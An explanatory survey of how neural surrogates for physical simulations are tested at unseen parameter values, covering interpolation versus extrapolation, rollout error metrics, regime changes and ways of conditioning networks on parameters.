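# Testing learned surrogates on unseen system parameters: interpolation and extrapolation in autoregressive forecasting

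## What is a learned surrogate, and what is a system parameter?

A learned surrogate is a neural network that stands in for a numerical simulation, such as one of the weather or of air moving past a car. These simulations solve equations step by step, which becomes slow and expensive when a study needs thousands of runs. A surrogate learns from recorded simulation runs or from measurements, then computes the next state of the system directly from the present one, usually much faster than the solver. The recorded runs cover only some settings of the system, such as a handful of viscosities or flow speeds up to a certain limit, but users want forecasts at other settings too. Forecasting at a setting between the training values is parameter interpolation, and forecasting at one outside them is parameter extrapolation.

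Surrogates are older than neural networks. Engineers have long built them by simplifying the physics, for example by working in two dimensions instead of three, or by stopping an iterative calculation before it converges. *From Numerical Simulators of PDEs to Neural Emulators and Back* (Köhler, 2026) compares these with data-driven surrogates, which fit patterns in example runs and lose some of the guarantees of first principles. (PDEs, or partial differential equations, govern fields such as temperature or velocity.) Early data-driven surrogates compressed the state and approximated its rate of change, but still used a classical method to step through time. Recent networks, which Köhler calls neural emulators, replace both the physics and the time-stepping.

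### States, parameters and the flow map

At any moment a system has a state, x(t), the list of numbers that describes it, such as the velocity of a fluid at every point of a grid. A system parameter, p, is a number that stays fixed during a run and sets how the state changes. Together they determine the next state:

x(t+1) = F(x(t), p)

Some systems change in discrete steps, like an insect population with one generation a year. Most physical systems change continuously, so we choose a time interval and define F as the function that maps each state to the state one interval later. This function is called the flow map, and numerical solvers approximate it.

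Burgers' equation is a standard one-dimensional test case:

∂u/∂t + ½ ∂(u²)/∂x = ν ∂²u/∂x²

The state is the velocity u along a line, and the parameter is the viscosity ν. The term with u² steepens waves and the term with ν smooths them, so the same starting wave develops a sharper front when ν is smaller. For flow past an obstacle, the usual parameter is the Reynolds number, which is speed times length divided by viscosity. Higher Reynolds numbers give more chaotic flow with finer structure.

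A user can change the starting state, which applies the same rule at another point, or the parameter value, which changes the rule.

### How a parameter changes long-run behaviour

The logistic map is a one-line model of a population, with x as a fraction of the largest possible size and r as the growth rate:

x(t+1) = r x(t) (1 − x(t))

A small population multiplies by about r in each generation, and the factor 1 − x cuts back a large one. The biologist Robert May made the map famous in *Simple Mathematical Models with Very Complicated Dynamics* (1976). Its long-run behaviour depends on r:

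| Growth rate r | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | settles at one value, 1 − 1/r |
| 3 to about 3.449 | alternates between two values |
| about 3.449 to 3.570 | repeats a cycle of 4 values, then 8, 16 and so on |
| 3.570 to 4 | chaos, broken by narrow windows of stable cycles |

The value 1 − 1/r is a fixed point, meaning that a population of that size stays there. Whether other populations approach it depends on the slope of the curve at that point, 2 − r, because each step multiplies a small deviation by the slope. At r = 2.5 the slope is −0.5, so each step halves the deviation and flips its sign, and the population converges to 0.6. At r = 3 the slope reaches −1. Beyond that, deviations grow and the population alternates between two values, which are 0.479 and 0.824 at r = 3.3. As r increases further, this cycle loses its stability in the same way and is replaced by a cycle of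 four values. The doublings come at ever closer values of r, and infinitely many have occurred by r = 3.570. May offered the transition from a stable point to chaos as a metaphor for the onset of turbulence in a fluid.

An attractor is the set of states that trajectories settle into. In the logistic map, it can be a point, a cycle or, in chaos, a more complicated set. A regime is a range of parameter values with the same kind of long-run behaviour, and a bifurcation is the change from one kind to another as the parameter crosses a critical value.

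A bifurcation can occur without a jump in F. For any x between 0 and 1, the rules for r = 2.9 and r = 3.1 give next values that differ by at most 0.05. But the population settles at 0.655 when r = 2.9, and keeps alternating between 0.558 and 0.765 when r = 3.1. So a surrogate can make only small errors at each step near r = 3 and still predict the wrong long-term behavior.

### Training on one step, forecasting many

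A surrogate is a function f with many adjustable weights, which are tuned in training so that f(x(t), p) is close to the true x(t+1). The standard method takes pairs of consecutive states from the recorded runs and minimises the average squared difference between the predicted and true next states. Each prediction starts from a true state, and its error is called the one-step error.

A forecast needs more than one step. The user supplies a starting state, the network predicts the next one, and this prediction becomes the next input:

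x̂(t+1) = f(x̂(t), p)

This is a rollout, and this kind of forecasting is called autoregressive. After the first step, every input is one of the network's own slightly wrong outputs, which one-step training never supplied. In a typical experiment from *Sensitivity-Constrained Neural Operators for Data-Efficient Forward and Inverse Modeling* (2026), a one-step network trained on the first 12.5 seconds of simulated flows, then ran on its own predictions out to 25 seconds. Many researchers now expose the network to such errors during training, either by adding noise to the inputs or by rolling out several steps and correcting the network on all of them. Kohl, Chen and Thuerey (2023) found in *Benchmarking Autoregressive Conditional Diffusion Models for Turbulent Flow Simulation* that eight-step training rollouts worked best for their flow problems.

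In the narrowest design, which Köhler studies, the network has no input for p. It is trained for one equation at one viscosity, with one grid and one time step, so a user who wants another viscosity must train another network. Forecasting across parameter values normally requires conditioning, which means giving the network the value as an input. Kohl and colleagues, for instance, add the Reynolds number to every state as a constant field.

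The function f can take many forms. Five families account for most of the experiments on unseen parameters:

- A U-Net applies small learned filters to a field at several resolutions, from fine to coarse and back, so that distant parts of the field can influence each other within a few layers.
- A Fourier neural operator rewrites the field as a sum of waves, multiplies the lowest frequencies (typically 12 to 20 of them) by learned numbers, and converts the result back.
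- A transformer splits its input into pieces, such as patches of a field or past states, and computes how strongly each piece should draw on the others.
- A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it bit by bit, guided by the previous states, until a next state remains. Different noise gives a different forecast, so the model can produce a spread of possible futures. Kohl and colleagues used 20 to 100 denoising steps for each step of simulated time.
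- A reservoir computer passes its input through a large recurrent network whose internal connections stay fixed at random values, and training adjusts only the output layer. When the input comes from a system at a given parameter value, the internal state becomes an approximate copy of that system's attractor in a higher dimension, according to *Can Transformers predict system collapse in dynamical systems?* (2026).

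With p fixed, a trained network of any form is a function from states to states, as F is. Applied repeatedly, it is a dynamical system with its own attractor. As p varies, it can also have its own bifurcations, which may occur at different values of p than the true ones. *Learning Chaos Without Seeing Chaos* (2026) treats a small transformer this way. The transformer takes r and the current x of a logistic map and returns the next x, so one can solve for its fixed points and cycles, compute the slope there, and check whether the fixed point loses stability near r = 3. The same approach works for a network that takes several past states as input if the whole window of past states is treated as the state.

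### Measuring how wrong a forecast is

Relative L2 error measures how far a predicted state is from the true state at the same moment. It is the square root of the sum of squared differences over all grid points, divided by the square root of the sum of squared true values. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast of zeros everywhere scores 1.

In a chaotic system, the relative L2 error stops being informative after a while. The Lyapunov exponent, λ, is the rate at which two nearby trajectories separate, so a small gap d grows to about d·e^(λt) after time t. A positive exponent means chaos. In the logistic map at r = 2.5, each step near the stable fixed point halves a deviation, so the exponent is ln 0.5, or about −0.69 per step. The Lorenz system, a three-variable model of atmospheric convection, has a largest exponent of about 0.9 at its standard parameter values. An error of one part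 in a million therefore grows to the size of the state in about 15 units of time. After that, even the exact equations give a large relative L2 error if they start from a slightly wrong state.

Long forecasts call for a comparison of long-run behaviour instead. The Wasserstein-1 distance compares the distribution of states in a long rollout with that of the true system. If each distribution is a pile of sand, it is the least average distance the sand must move to turn one pile into the other. Suppose a surrogate of the logistic map at r = 3.3 settles wrongly at the fixed point, 0.697. The true population spends half its time at 0.479 and half at 0.824, so half of the sand must move 0.218 and half 0.127, an average of 0.172. Herz, Pals and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamic-Probabilistic Consistency Gap in Chaotic Surrogate Modeling*, regard short-horizon accuracy as insufficient for a surrogate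 of a chaotic system and also require it to reproduce the shape of the attractor, the long-run distribution of states and the Lyapunov exponents.

Networks can pass the one-step test and fail the others. Park, Yang and Chandramoorthy (2024), in *When are dynamical systems learned from time series data statistically accurate?*, trained networks on 10,000 points from the Lorenz system. A plain fully connected network had an average relative error below 5% on 8,000 test points. When run for a long time, it drifted into orbits unlike almost any true one, and its Wasserstein-1 distance from the true distribution was 19.0. The distance fell to 0.68 when training also matched the Jacobian, the table of derivatives that describes how a small change in the state alters the next state. The plain network's largest Lyapunov exponent was nearly correct, but its strongly negative exponent, the rate at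 which trajectories are pulled back onto the attractor, was wrong, so a correct largest exponent does not guarantee a correct attractor.

Park and colleagues kept the parameters fixed. At unseen parameter values, one-step error and the Wasserstein-1 distance of rollouts can move in opposite directions. Between 6,000 and 10,000 training updates, the one-step squared error of the transformer in *Learning Chaos Without Seeing Chaos* fell by more than three quarters outside the training range, while the Wasserstein-1 distance of its rollouts there rose from 0.030 to 0.087.

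### Why forecasts at new parameter values matter

A surrogate has to earn back what it cost to build. *No Free Lunch in Flow Surrogates under Time-Varying Boundary Conditions* (2026) gives a simple estimate for the case in which the trained network runs in negligible time. The number of forecasts needed to break even is about

N + (training time) / (time of one solver run)

where N is the number of simulations in the training set. With 1,000 training runs, as *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations* (2026) points out, a surrogate cannot break even below about 1,000 forecasts, however fast it is. In *Efficient Neural Surrogates for Linear Radiation Transport* (2026), a transformer-based surrogate needed 917 forecasts to repay its data and training on one benchmark and 781 on another, where each conventional run took longer.

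These counts favour the surrogate when it is compared with the slow, accurate solver that produced the training data. *Breakeven complexity* (2026) argues for a stricter comparison with a classical solver that uses a coarser grid or fewer time steps, so that its error matches the surrogate's. The surrogate usually needs more forecasts to make up for its upfront compute in this comparison.

A forecast counts towards this total only if its result isn't already known, so repeating a training run doesn't count. Some users need forecasts from new starting states at a parameter value used in training, and a surrogate trained at that one value may be enough for them. But an engineer searching for the best design, or for the speed at which a flow becomes unsteady, has to vary the parameter, and an automated search can take thousands of evaluations. In real-time control, speed matters more than total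 computation, but operating conditions will still seldom match a training value exactly.

Extending the training range requires additional simulations, each of which raises N. Flows at higher Reynolds numbers also need finer grids, so the new runs take more compute than the old ones. *Breakeven complexity* also suggests that surrogates may become more worthwhile as the simulation they replace gets harder. A surrogate may therefore save the most compute in the part of the parameter range where training data are hardest to generate.

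Tests usually start close to the training data and then move beyond it. *Fast Surrogate Modeling of Excitable and Oscillatory FitzHugh-Nagumo Dynamics* (2026) tests a surrogate for a simple model of nerve-cell firing, first on single steps and long rollouts for 1,600 trajectories whose parameter combinations and starting states were absent from training, then on parameter values outside the training ranges. Such tests check whether a surrogate forecasts correctly between the parameter values it was trained on, and whether it forecasts correctly beyond them.

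## Which unseen parameters count as interpolation, and which as extrapolation?

With a single parameter, a test counts as parameter interpolation if the unseen value lies between the smallest and largest training values, and as parameter extrapolation if it lies outside that range. An interpolation test may use a value between two neighbouring training values, or a value in a gap, which is a range from which the experimenters deliberately left out all training runs. A test in a gap is called a gap test, and an extrapolation test is called an edge test.

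Goel, Chalapathi and colleagues (2026) include all of these in *PDEInvBench*, a collection of simulations of five physical systems. For one system, a stirred two-dimensional flow, they chose 120 viscosities from 0.00001 to 0.01, each a fixed multiple of the one before, and divided them as follows:

| Part of the split | Viscosities |
|---|---|
| Training range, with some values held out for testing | 0.00002 to 0.00016 and 0.00063 to 0.005 |
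| Gap | 0.00016 to 0.00063 |
| Edges | 0.00001 to 0.00002 and 0.005 to 0.01 |

Neighbouring viscosities differ by about 6%, so a held-out value inside the training range has a close neighbour in training. At the centre of the gap, the nearest training value is a factor of two away, as it is at the far end of each edge. The gap and edge tests therefore reach equally far from the training data, but only the gap has training data on both sides.

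Goel and colleagues describe the gap as the middle 16% of parameter values and each edge as the outermost 10%. But the gap intervals they list cover 20% of the range for viscosity, on a log scale, and about 40% for the parameters of a reaction-diffusion system, which models two interacting chemicals.

They built the split for an inverse problem, in which networks estimate a flow's viscosity from a few frames. The same runs can also test forecasters, because the split sorts runs by viscosity regardless of what the network receives and predicts. The error figures do not carry over to forecasting, because at an edge of the viscosity range the inverse network has to output a viscosity outside the range of its training targets, whereas a forecaster receives that viscosity as an input.

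Forecasting studies use the same designs. Kohl and colleagues, for example, leave out a band of Mach numbers (flow speed divided by the speed of sound) to make a gap test. For each of four simulated flows, *Beyond Local Accuracy* (Park, Koric and colleagues, 2026) reserves the five runs with the lowest Reynolds numbers and the five with the highest for testing.

You can't reliably tell from a test's name whether it covers interpolation or extrapolation. *GEPS* (2024) uses "out-distribution" for ten new parameter combinations drawn from the same ranges as the 1,200 training combinations. *Unisolver* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reports "zero-shot" results (without further training on data from the new parameters) at six unseen viscosities. Four lie between training values and two lie outside the training range.

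### Several parameters at once

A corner test uses parameter values that each lie within their training range, but in a combination unlike any in the training runs. For example, a surrogate might be trained on flows with speeds from 0.5 to 2 and viscosities from 0.001 to 0.004, but with no run that has both a speed above 1.25 and a viscosity below 0.0025, perhaps because those flows need the finest grids. If speed is plotted horizontally and viscosity vertically, the bottom right quarter of the box of training ranges is empty. A test at speed 1.9 and viscosity 0.0012 falls in that quarter.

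One way to classify such a test is by the convex hull of the training points, the region inside a rubber band stretched around them. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) defines interpolation as prediction inside this hull or on its boundary. In the drawing, the band runs diagonally across the empty quarter, from speed 1.25 at the bottom of the box to viscosity 0.0025 at its right side. The test at speed 1.9 and viscosity 0.0012 is inside the box but outside the band, so it counts as extrapolation. A test at speed 1.5 and viscosity 0.002 is inside the band, so it counts as interpolation even though the quarter around it has no training points.

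The hull is therefore stricter than the box but can still include regions with no training data. Schweidtmann, Weber and colleagues point out in *Obey validity limits of data-driven models* (2020) that it ignores holes in the data, gaps between separate clusters, and boundaries that curve inwards. They consider staying inside the hull necessary but not sufficient for a trustworthy prediction. Their method first searches the data for holes and clusters. If it finds any, it trains a classifier to outline the region that the data cover, and otherwise it uses the hull. The network's output alone does not show whether an input lies outside the region covered by the training data. In an example from *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (2013), one quadrant of a two-variable problem contains no training data, but a random forest (an average of many decision trees) still makes predictions there by continuing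 the pattern it fitted elsewhere.

The hull also works only when there are few inputs. Balestriero and colleagues argue that with more than 100 input dimensions, a new sample almost never falls inside the hull of the training set. A flow on a 64 by 64 grid has 4,096 values, so by this definition nearly every state given to a surrogate is an extrapolation, even in the ordinary test set. The definition can still distinguish interpolation from extrapolation when applied only to the system parameters, because there are few of them. *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (Bonnasse-Gahot, 2022) found that closeness to the training data tracks accuracy better than hull membership does, which is a reason to measure the distance to the nearest training runs.

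When a surrogate has many parameters, most of its training range lies near the boundary. A parameter sampled uniformly falls in the outer tenth at either end of its range 20% of the time. With five parameters sampled independently, at least one does so 67% of the time. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks as Fast Surrogate Models for Electrochemical Flow Reactors* (2026) therefore adds in-range tests concentrated near the boundary for its five-parameter surrogate. To test extrapolation, it raises one parameter above its training maximum and draws the other four from inside their ranges, so any extra error can be attributed to the raised parameter.

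Other designs change all the parameters at once. *PDEInvBench* takes its extreme tests for the three-parameter reaction-diffusion system from the corners of the parameter cube, where all three values are extreme. *Towards Generalizable PDE Dynamics Forecasting via Physics-Guided Invariant Learning* (2025) describes a pendulum experiment with 16 training settings and 8 test settings, in which the four parameters are drawn from separate ranges for training and testing. When the error on such a test is large, it is unclear which parameter caused it.

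The size of the region missing from the training data also affects error. *A surrogate model for topology optimisation of elastic structures via parametric autoencoders* (2025) tested a surrogate that predicts the best shape for a loaded structure. The surrogate was trained twelve times, each time with a different part of 2,700 computed designs held out. Its error was higher when the training data included less information about the region under test. This surrogate predicts a fixed design, so its errors could not build up over a rollout.

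### Parameters that act together

A test outside the box can also be similar to problems seen in training. The laws of physics do not depend on the choice of units, so a system's behaviour depends only on combinations of its parameters in which the units cancel. By Buckingham's Π theorem, the number of these combinations is the number of variables minus the number of basic units involved. For example, speed, viscosity and length are three variables involving two basic units, length and time, so they form one combination, the Reynolds number.

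If the training runs are instead spread throughout the box and the obstacle has length 1, the Reynolds number in training ranges from 0.5 × 1 / 0.004 = 125 to 2 × 1 / 0.001 = 2,000. A test at speed 3 and viscosity 0.003 has a speed 50% above the training maximum, but its Reynolds number is 1,000, well inside the range. A training run at speed 2 and viscosity 0.002 has the same Reynolds number. If the two flows also start from states of the same shape, they are identical after rescaling velocity and time.

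To see why, divide every velocity by the speed U and every length by L, and measure time in units of L/U, the time the flow takes to travel one obstacle length. The Navier-Stokes equations, which govern the flow, become

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + (1/Re) ∇²u

where p is the rescaled pressure and Re is the Reynolds number. Speed and viscosity now appear only through Re.

A network benefits only if its inputs and outputs are rescaled in the same way. It must receive the Reynolds number in place of the separate parameters, along with velocities divided by U, and its predictions must be multiplied by U afterwards. The raw velocities would include values larger than any in training.

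The time step also needs to be rescaled. If the training states are 0.1 time units apart, one step covers 0.05 of L/U at speed 0.5 and 0.2 at speed 2. At speed 3 it covers 0.3, which is outside the training range even with rescaled velocities. Saving states at a fixed fraction of L/U avoids this. With a fraction of 0.1, the interval is 0.2 time units at speed 0.5 and about 0.033 at speed 3.

Any other influence on the flow has to match as well. If a constant force F per unit mass stirs the fluid, FL/U² is a second dimensionless combination. It ranges from 0.25F to 4F across the training speeds but falls to 0.11F at speed 3, so the test would be an extrapolation even though its Reynolds number is within the training range.

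Rodríguez-Arelis and Welch (2023), in *Data-Adaptive Dimensional Analysis for Accurate Interpolation and Extrapolation in Computer Experiments*, illustrate the principle with a right-angled triangle. A model trained on sides of a few centimetres has to extrapolate far to predict the longest side of a triangle measured in kilometres. If it instead predicts the ratio of the longest side to one short side from the ratio of the two short sides, a triangle of 5 km by 3 km gives it the same input as one of 5 cm by 3 cm. They found that such dimensionless variables can make statistical surrogates much more accurate, even far outside the original ranges, but some choices of these variables did worse than the raw ones.

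Rescaling can also make a corner test easier to classify. In the drawing with the empty quarter, the highest Reynolds number in training is 1.25 / 0.001 = 1,250. The test at speed 1.9 and viscosity 0.0012 has a Reynolds number of about 1,580, so it becomes an edge test. The test at speed 1.5 and viscosity 0.002 has a Reynolds number of 750 and becomes interpolation.

A single simulation can contain several values of the dimensionless parameter. *Scale-Consistent Learning for Partial Differential Equations* (Li, Lanthaler and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that a window half as wide as the full flow, cut out and enlarged to full size, obeys the same equations at half the Reynolds number. Fluid enters and leaves through the sides of the window, so the network also needs the values on the window's boundary. Earlier attempts to train on rescaled copies of flows brought little improvement. Li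 and colleagues suggest this may be partly because rescaled velocities fall outside the natural range of the inputs.

### How far outside is a test?

How far a parameter lies from the training range depends on whether distance is measured on a raw or a logarithmic scale. For viscosity, ratios are a more natural measure than raw differences, because viscosity often varies over several factors of ten and the smallest eddies in a turbulent flow shrink by a fixed factor each time it falls by a fixed factor. In *PDEInvBench*, the upper and lower edges for the stirred flow each cover a factor of two in viscosity, but the upper edge takes up half of the raw range and the lower edge about 0.1% of it. An edge test also cannot go below the smallest value by 10% of the raw range, because the viscosity would be negative.

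The two measures can differ greatly on the same pair of tests. Zhou and colleagues trained on viscosities from 0.00001 to 0.001 and tested just below that range, at 0.000008, and above it, at 0.002. The raw distance to the nearest training value is 500 times larger for the upper test, but the ratios are 1.25 for the lower test and 2 for the upper. Their Fourier neural operator had a relative L2 error of 0.070 at the lower test, close to its 0.067 at the nearest training value. At the upper test the error was 0.206, against 0.001 at the nearest training value. The upper test is farther away by both measures, so these two results don't show which measure predicts error better.

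A change of regime can matter more than distance from the training parameters. Suppose we train a surrogate of the logistic map on growth rates from 2.6 to 2.95. At 2.3, which is 0.3 below the range, the true population still settles at one value. At 3.05, only 0.1 above the range, it alternates between 0.590 and 0.738. The same problem can arise in a gap between training ranges. If training covers 2.6 to 2.95 and 3.46 to 3.54, the populations in the data either settle at one value or repeat a cycle of four. A test at 3.3 is parameter interpolation, but the true population there repeats a cycle of two, which is absent from the training data.

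In *Topological Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, Trede, Doll and colleagues (2026) define generalisation by regime alone. Two systems are topologically equivalent if a continuous, reversible deformation of the state space turns the trajectories of one into those of the other and preserves their direction in time. A steady state that trajectories spiral into is equivalent to one they approach directly, because a deformation can unwind the spiral. A steady state is not equivalent to a repeating cycle, because no such deformation turns a point into a loop. Topological out-of-domain generalisation means forecasting correctly in a regime that is not equivalent to any in training. Crossing a bifurcation always leads to a regime that is not equivalent to the one before it.

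Some tests change both the distance from the training range and the regime. *PIDM-DP* (2026), which presents a diffusion model for reconstructing the states of chaotic systems, takes its out-of-range parameters from qualitatively different regimes, such as the boundary of chaos in the Lorenz system. Poor results on these parameters could come from either change, and separating the two would require a second test at a similar distance within the original regime.

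### New starting states and longer forecasts

A surrogate can also be given unfamiliar inputs when the system parameters have not changed. Nguyen and Sandfeld (2026), in *Out-of-distribution generalization of deep-learning surrogates for 2D PDE-generated dynamics*, tested this case by changing only the initial conditions and keeping the equations, parameters and grid the same. They trained networks on datasets from five families of equations, with at most 100 simulations per dataset. In a model of crystal defects, for instance, the test runs began with sparse loops or line-like structures that the random generator for the training runs does not produce. Over 100-step rollouts, their U-Net kept physical totals such as mass and energy closer to the true values than the more complex networks did, including from moderately unfamiliar starting states. Because the parameters stayed fixed, these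 results don't show how the networks would handle new parameter values.

A shift in initial conditions can itself change the regime, because some systems have more than one attractor at the same parameter values. For example, a model neuron can either fire repeatedly or stay at rest, depending on where it starts. Göring, Hess and colleagues (2024) prove in *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* that general-purpose networks, without suitable built-in structure, generally cannot learn the behaviour around an attractor missing from their training data.

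A result is hard to interpret when the distributions of starting states and system parameters both change between training and testing. *MetaPhysiCa* (2023) defines these two shifts separately. In *Bridging Spectral Operator Learning and U-Net Hierarchies* (2026), networks trained at a viscosity of 0.00001 forecast flows at 0.0001 and 0.001, but the test flows came from separately generated files, probably with different starting states and possibly with different stirring. The paper acknowledges that its test confounds these effects, and it warns against comparing errors across viscosities because more viscous flows are smoother.

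Starting every run from the same set of states separates the effect of a new parameter from the effect of new states only at the first step, because after that the parameter changes which states occur. Goel and colleagues evolve the same set of random fields at each viscosity, but they let the stirred flow run for 40 time units before recording, so the first recorded state already depends on the viscosity.

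Forecasting past the training time is another kind of shift. *Generalizing PDE Emulation with Equation-Aware Neural Operators* (Zhu, Raccuglia and Brenner, 2025) reports it separately from results on held-out parameters. In a system that has settled onto its attractor, later states resemble earlier ones, and the main difficulty is the build-up of error. A flow with no stirring loses energy and slows down, so its later states can be new to the network. If such a flow starts at a Reynolds number of 125, the bottom of the range in the earlier example, and its speed halves, the Reynolds number based on its current speed is about 62, although its viscosity has not changed.

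## How is the network told the parameter value?

One surrogate can forecast at several parameter values only if its input distinguishes them. A network can take the parameter value p as an input, use it to rescale its internal values, or use it to set its weights. Some surrogates are not given p and must infer it from recent states. These options differ little in what a large enough network can represent. *Meshless Latent Dynamics Models for Model Order Reduction* (2026) proves that even a shallow network can approximate functions of state and parameter to any accuracy if the parameter scales and shifts its first layer. The differences matter more beyond the training range, where no data constrain the network and its predictions depend on its structure.

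### Adding the value to the input

The simplest method appends p to the state. On a grid this means an extra channel, like the constant field with which Kohl and colleagues supply the Reynolds number. The first layer then computes hidden values

h = σ(W x + w p + b)

where W, w and b are learned and σ is a fixed nonlinear function. The parameter shifts each hidden value by an amount proportional to p. Nothing in this formula multiplies p by x, although many equations do. In the logistic map, for example, the next state is r times x(1 − x), so the network has to piece the product together from shifted nonlinear functions. Training data can teach it to do this inside the range. Outside, the result depends on σ. With the common choice max(0, z), the network continues in straight lines whose slopes no training run has checked. With tanh, which levels off at −1 and 1, a large p can leave hidden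 values that barely respond to the state.

A transformer can instead receive p as a separate token, one of the pieces among which it computes attention. In *Learning Chaos Without Seeing Chaos*, the growth rate r and each state x become vectors:

h_r = W_r r + b_r and h_t = W_x x(t) + b_x

Each vector also includes a learned label that marks it as a parameter or a state. The parameter r can affect the forecast only through attention, the only operation that mixes tokens. Attention computes a weighted average of vectors derived from all the tokens, with positive weights that sum to 1, and adds it to the state's vector. The vector computed from r moves along a straight line as r increases, inside the training range and beyond it. But its weight also depends on r and may approach 0 or 1 at values not covered in training.

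A reservoir computer can take p as an extra input to its recurrent network. Rao, Zhai and Lai (2026), in *RC Prediction*, describe a software package that updates the hidden values by

h(t+1) = (1 − a) h(t) + a tanh(W h(t) + W_in x(t) + k W_p (p + p0))

where a sets how much of the old hidden state each step replaces, and W, W_in and W_p hold the fixed random connections. The program squares every other hidden value, then predicts the next state as a weighted sum of the results. One linear regression, on data pooled from all the training parameter values, supplies the weights of that sum. Training therefore cannot change how any hidden unit responds to p. It can only combine the responses available, 500 of them by default, and the method assumes that some combination follows the true dependence on p. The tanh keeps the hidden values between −1 and 1 at any p, but an extreme p pushes them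 to those limits, where the state has little effect.

The gain k and offset p0 make the parameter's input comparable in size to the state's. In one experiment, *Can Transformers predict system collapse in dynamical systems?* uses a food-chain model with training carrying capacities of 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99. With the package's default gain of 0.5 and random weights between −1 and 1, going from 0.97 to 0.99 would change a unit's input by at most 0.01. A gain of 50 would raise that limit to 1. In the same experiment, p was appended to the state for both a transformer and a reservoir computer, but only the reservoir computer forecast the collapse beyond the training range, so the way p enters does not alone determine whether the forecast succeeds.

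### Scaling the hidden channels

Feature-wise linear modulation, or FiLM, multiplies each hidden channel by one number and adds another, and both numbers depend on p:

h → (1 + γ(p)) h + β(p)

*Parameter conditioned interpretable U-Net surrogate model for data-driven predictions of convection-diffusion-reaction processes* (2026) uses a small network to compute γ and β from the equation's coefficients, so the coefficients can amplify some of the U-Net's channels and suppress others. This suits systems in which p multiplies part of the equation. If one channel of a logistic-map surrogate holds x(1 − x), scaling it by r gives the exact rule at every r. But the small network has to learn that the scale increases linearly with r, and nothing enforces this outside the training range. An error in γ also multiplies the state's signal, and if γ falls below −1, the channel changes sign.

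Takamoto, Alesiani and Niepert (2023), in *Learning Neural PDE Solvers with Parameter-Guided Channel Attention*, built a module called CAPE on the same principle. It applies three operations to the current state: one acts on each grid point separately, one combines neighbouring points, and one works on the waves that make up the field. For each operation i, a two-layer network computes one scale per channel and multiplies the result z_i by it:

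a_i(p) = W2_i σ(W1_i p), v_i = a_i(p) z_i

Further layers combine the three results and add them to the current state to get a rough estimate of the next state. A base network, such as a Fourier neural operator, then makes the final prediction from the current state and this estimate. The design imitates implicit numerical methods, in which the formula for the next state contains the next state itself.

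Takamoto and colleagues first tested new starting states at the training parameter values. The table gives the relative L2 error of a Fourier neural operator.

| System | No parameter | Two past states | Extra channel | CAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advection (a wave carried at constant speed) | 0.69 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Burgers' equation | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Two-dimensional compressible flow | 1.06 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.80 |

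CAPE had the lowest error in each case, though its forecasts of the compressible flow were still poor. On a two-dimensional version of Burgers' equation, its advantage over an extra channel disappeared (0.0267 against 0.0274).

CAPE's accuracy at unseen parameter values depended on the equation. For Burgers' equation, its error was 0.155 at both the unseen viscosity 0.01 and the training viscosity 0.007. For advection, its error was at most 0.056 at each of the five training speeds, which ranged from 0.2 to 4. The error rose to 1.2 at the unseen speed 1.0, between two training speeds, and to 3.3 at 7.0, above the training range. A network without parameter input did better at both unseen speeds, with errors of about 0.7.

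Takamoto and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to the training speeds. The spacing of those speeds probably contributed. Each step lasts 0.05 time units and the domain has length 1, so a component with ten crests moves 0.35 of a wavelength per step at speed 0.7. At speed 2.0, the next training value, it moves exactly one wavelength and so appears not to have moved. Between the two speeds, the correct output goes through 0.65 of a cycle that the training data don't show. Viscosity is much easier to interpolate because it only damps each wave, by a factor that falls steadily as viscosity rises.

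### Changing the weights

The parameter can also alter the network's weights. Trede and colleagues study networks whose weights follow a straight line:

W(l) = W_c + l W_v

Here W_c and W_v are the same for every system, and l is a number (or short vector) that stands for the parameter. The form matches systems in which the parameter multiplies part of the rate of change:

dx/dt = f0(x) + p f1(x)

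In the Lorenz system and many models of populations and chemical reactions, the rate of change is linear in the parameters. If an equation contains p², one can use p² as the parameter. However, the state after a finite time step need not be linear in p, even when the rate of change is. For example, dx/dt = −p x gives x(t + Δ) = e^(−pΔ) x(t), which is not linear in p. A network that forecasts whole steps can then match the true dependence on p only over a limited range. The effect of any error in W_v also grows in proportion to the distance from the training range.

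Training can either set l from the known parameter p or learn a value of l for each training system without being given p. In the second case, forecasting at a new p also requires the relation between l and p.

A hypernetwork is a second network that outputs the weights of the forecaster. PHLieNet, the hypernetwork in *Beyond Static Models* (2025), learns a vector for each fixed anchor value of p across the training range. For any p, it blends these vectors, with the nearest anchors counting most, and computes the forecaster's weights from the blend. *Bifurcations from Weight Space* (Göbel and Cheng, 2026) compares PHLieNet with its own method, JEPAWG. JEPAWG trains one forecaster with p as an extra input, fine-tunes a copy at each of 800 to 1,024 parameter values, and trains another network to map p to the fine-tuned weights.

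Both methods assume that the best weights vary smoothly with p, but they behave differently outside the training range. PHLieNet's blend approaches the last anchor, so it returns nearly the same forecaster however far p is outside the range. JEPAWG continues the trend in the weights. Göbel and Cheng measured how long each forecast lasted before its error, relative to the spread of the true states, passed 0.2. In the Rössler system, a three-variable model that can be chaotic, the true cycle keeps shrinking as p falls below the training range, and JEPAWG's forecasts lasted 42.7 time units against 7.0 for PHLieNet. In the Lorenz system, the states settle at a fixed point when p is below the range. PHLieNet's forecasts lasted 15.5 time units there against 3.6 for JEPAWG, because JEPAWG's forecasters displaced or lost the fixed point. In the chaotic regime above the Lorenz range, both methods'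 forecasts lasted about 2 time units.

A third design switches between separate sets of weights. Li, Sun and Wang (2026), in *Generalized Neural Operator for Parametric and Boundary-Value Problems*, give each attention layer three or four alternative sets of attention weights, called kernels. A small network uses p to score the kernels and activates only the highest-scoring one. This assumes that the parameter range divides into a few regions, each of which one kernel can handle. A value of p outside the range still gets one of the existing kernels.

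### Describing the whole equation

Zhu and colleagues supply the coefficients of seven possible terms in a one-dimensional equation, in this order: u, u², u_x, u u_x, u_xx, u_xxx and u_xxxx, where each subscript x means one derivative in space. They write Burgers' equation as u_t = b u u_x + ν u_xx, so its encoding is

[0, 0, 0, b, ν, 0, 0]

The vector can then enter the network through any of the mechanisms already described. One of their networks combines FiLM, attention and coefficient-dependent scaling of its Fourier layers.

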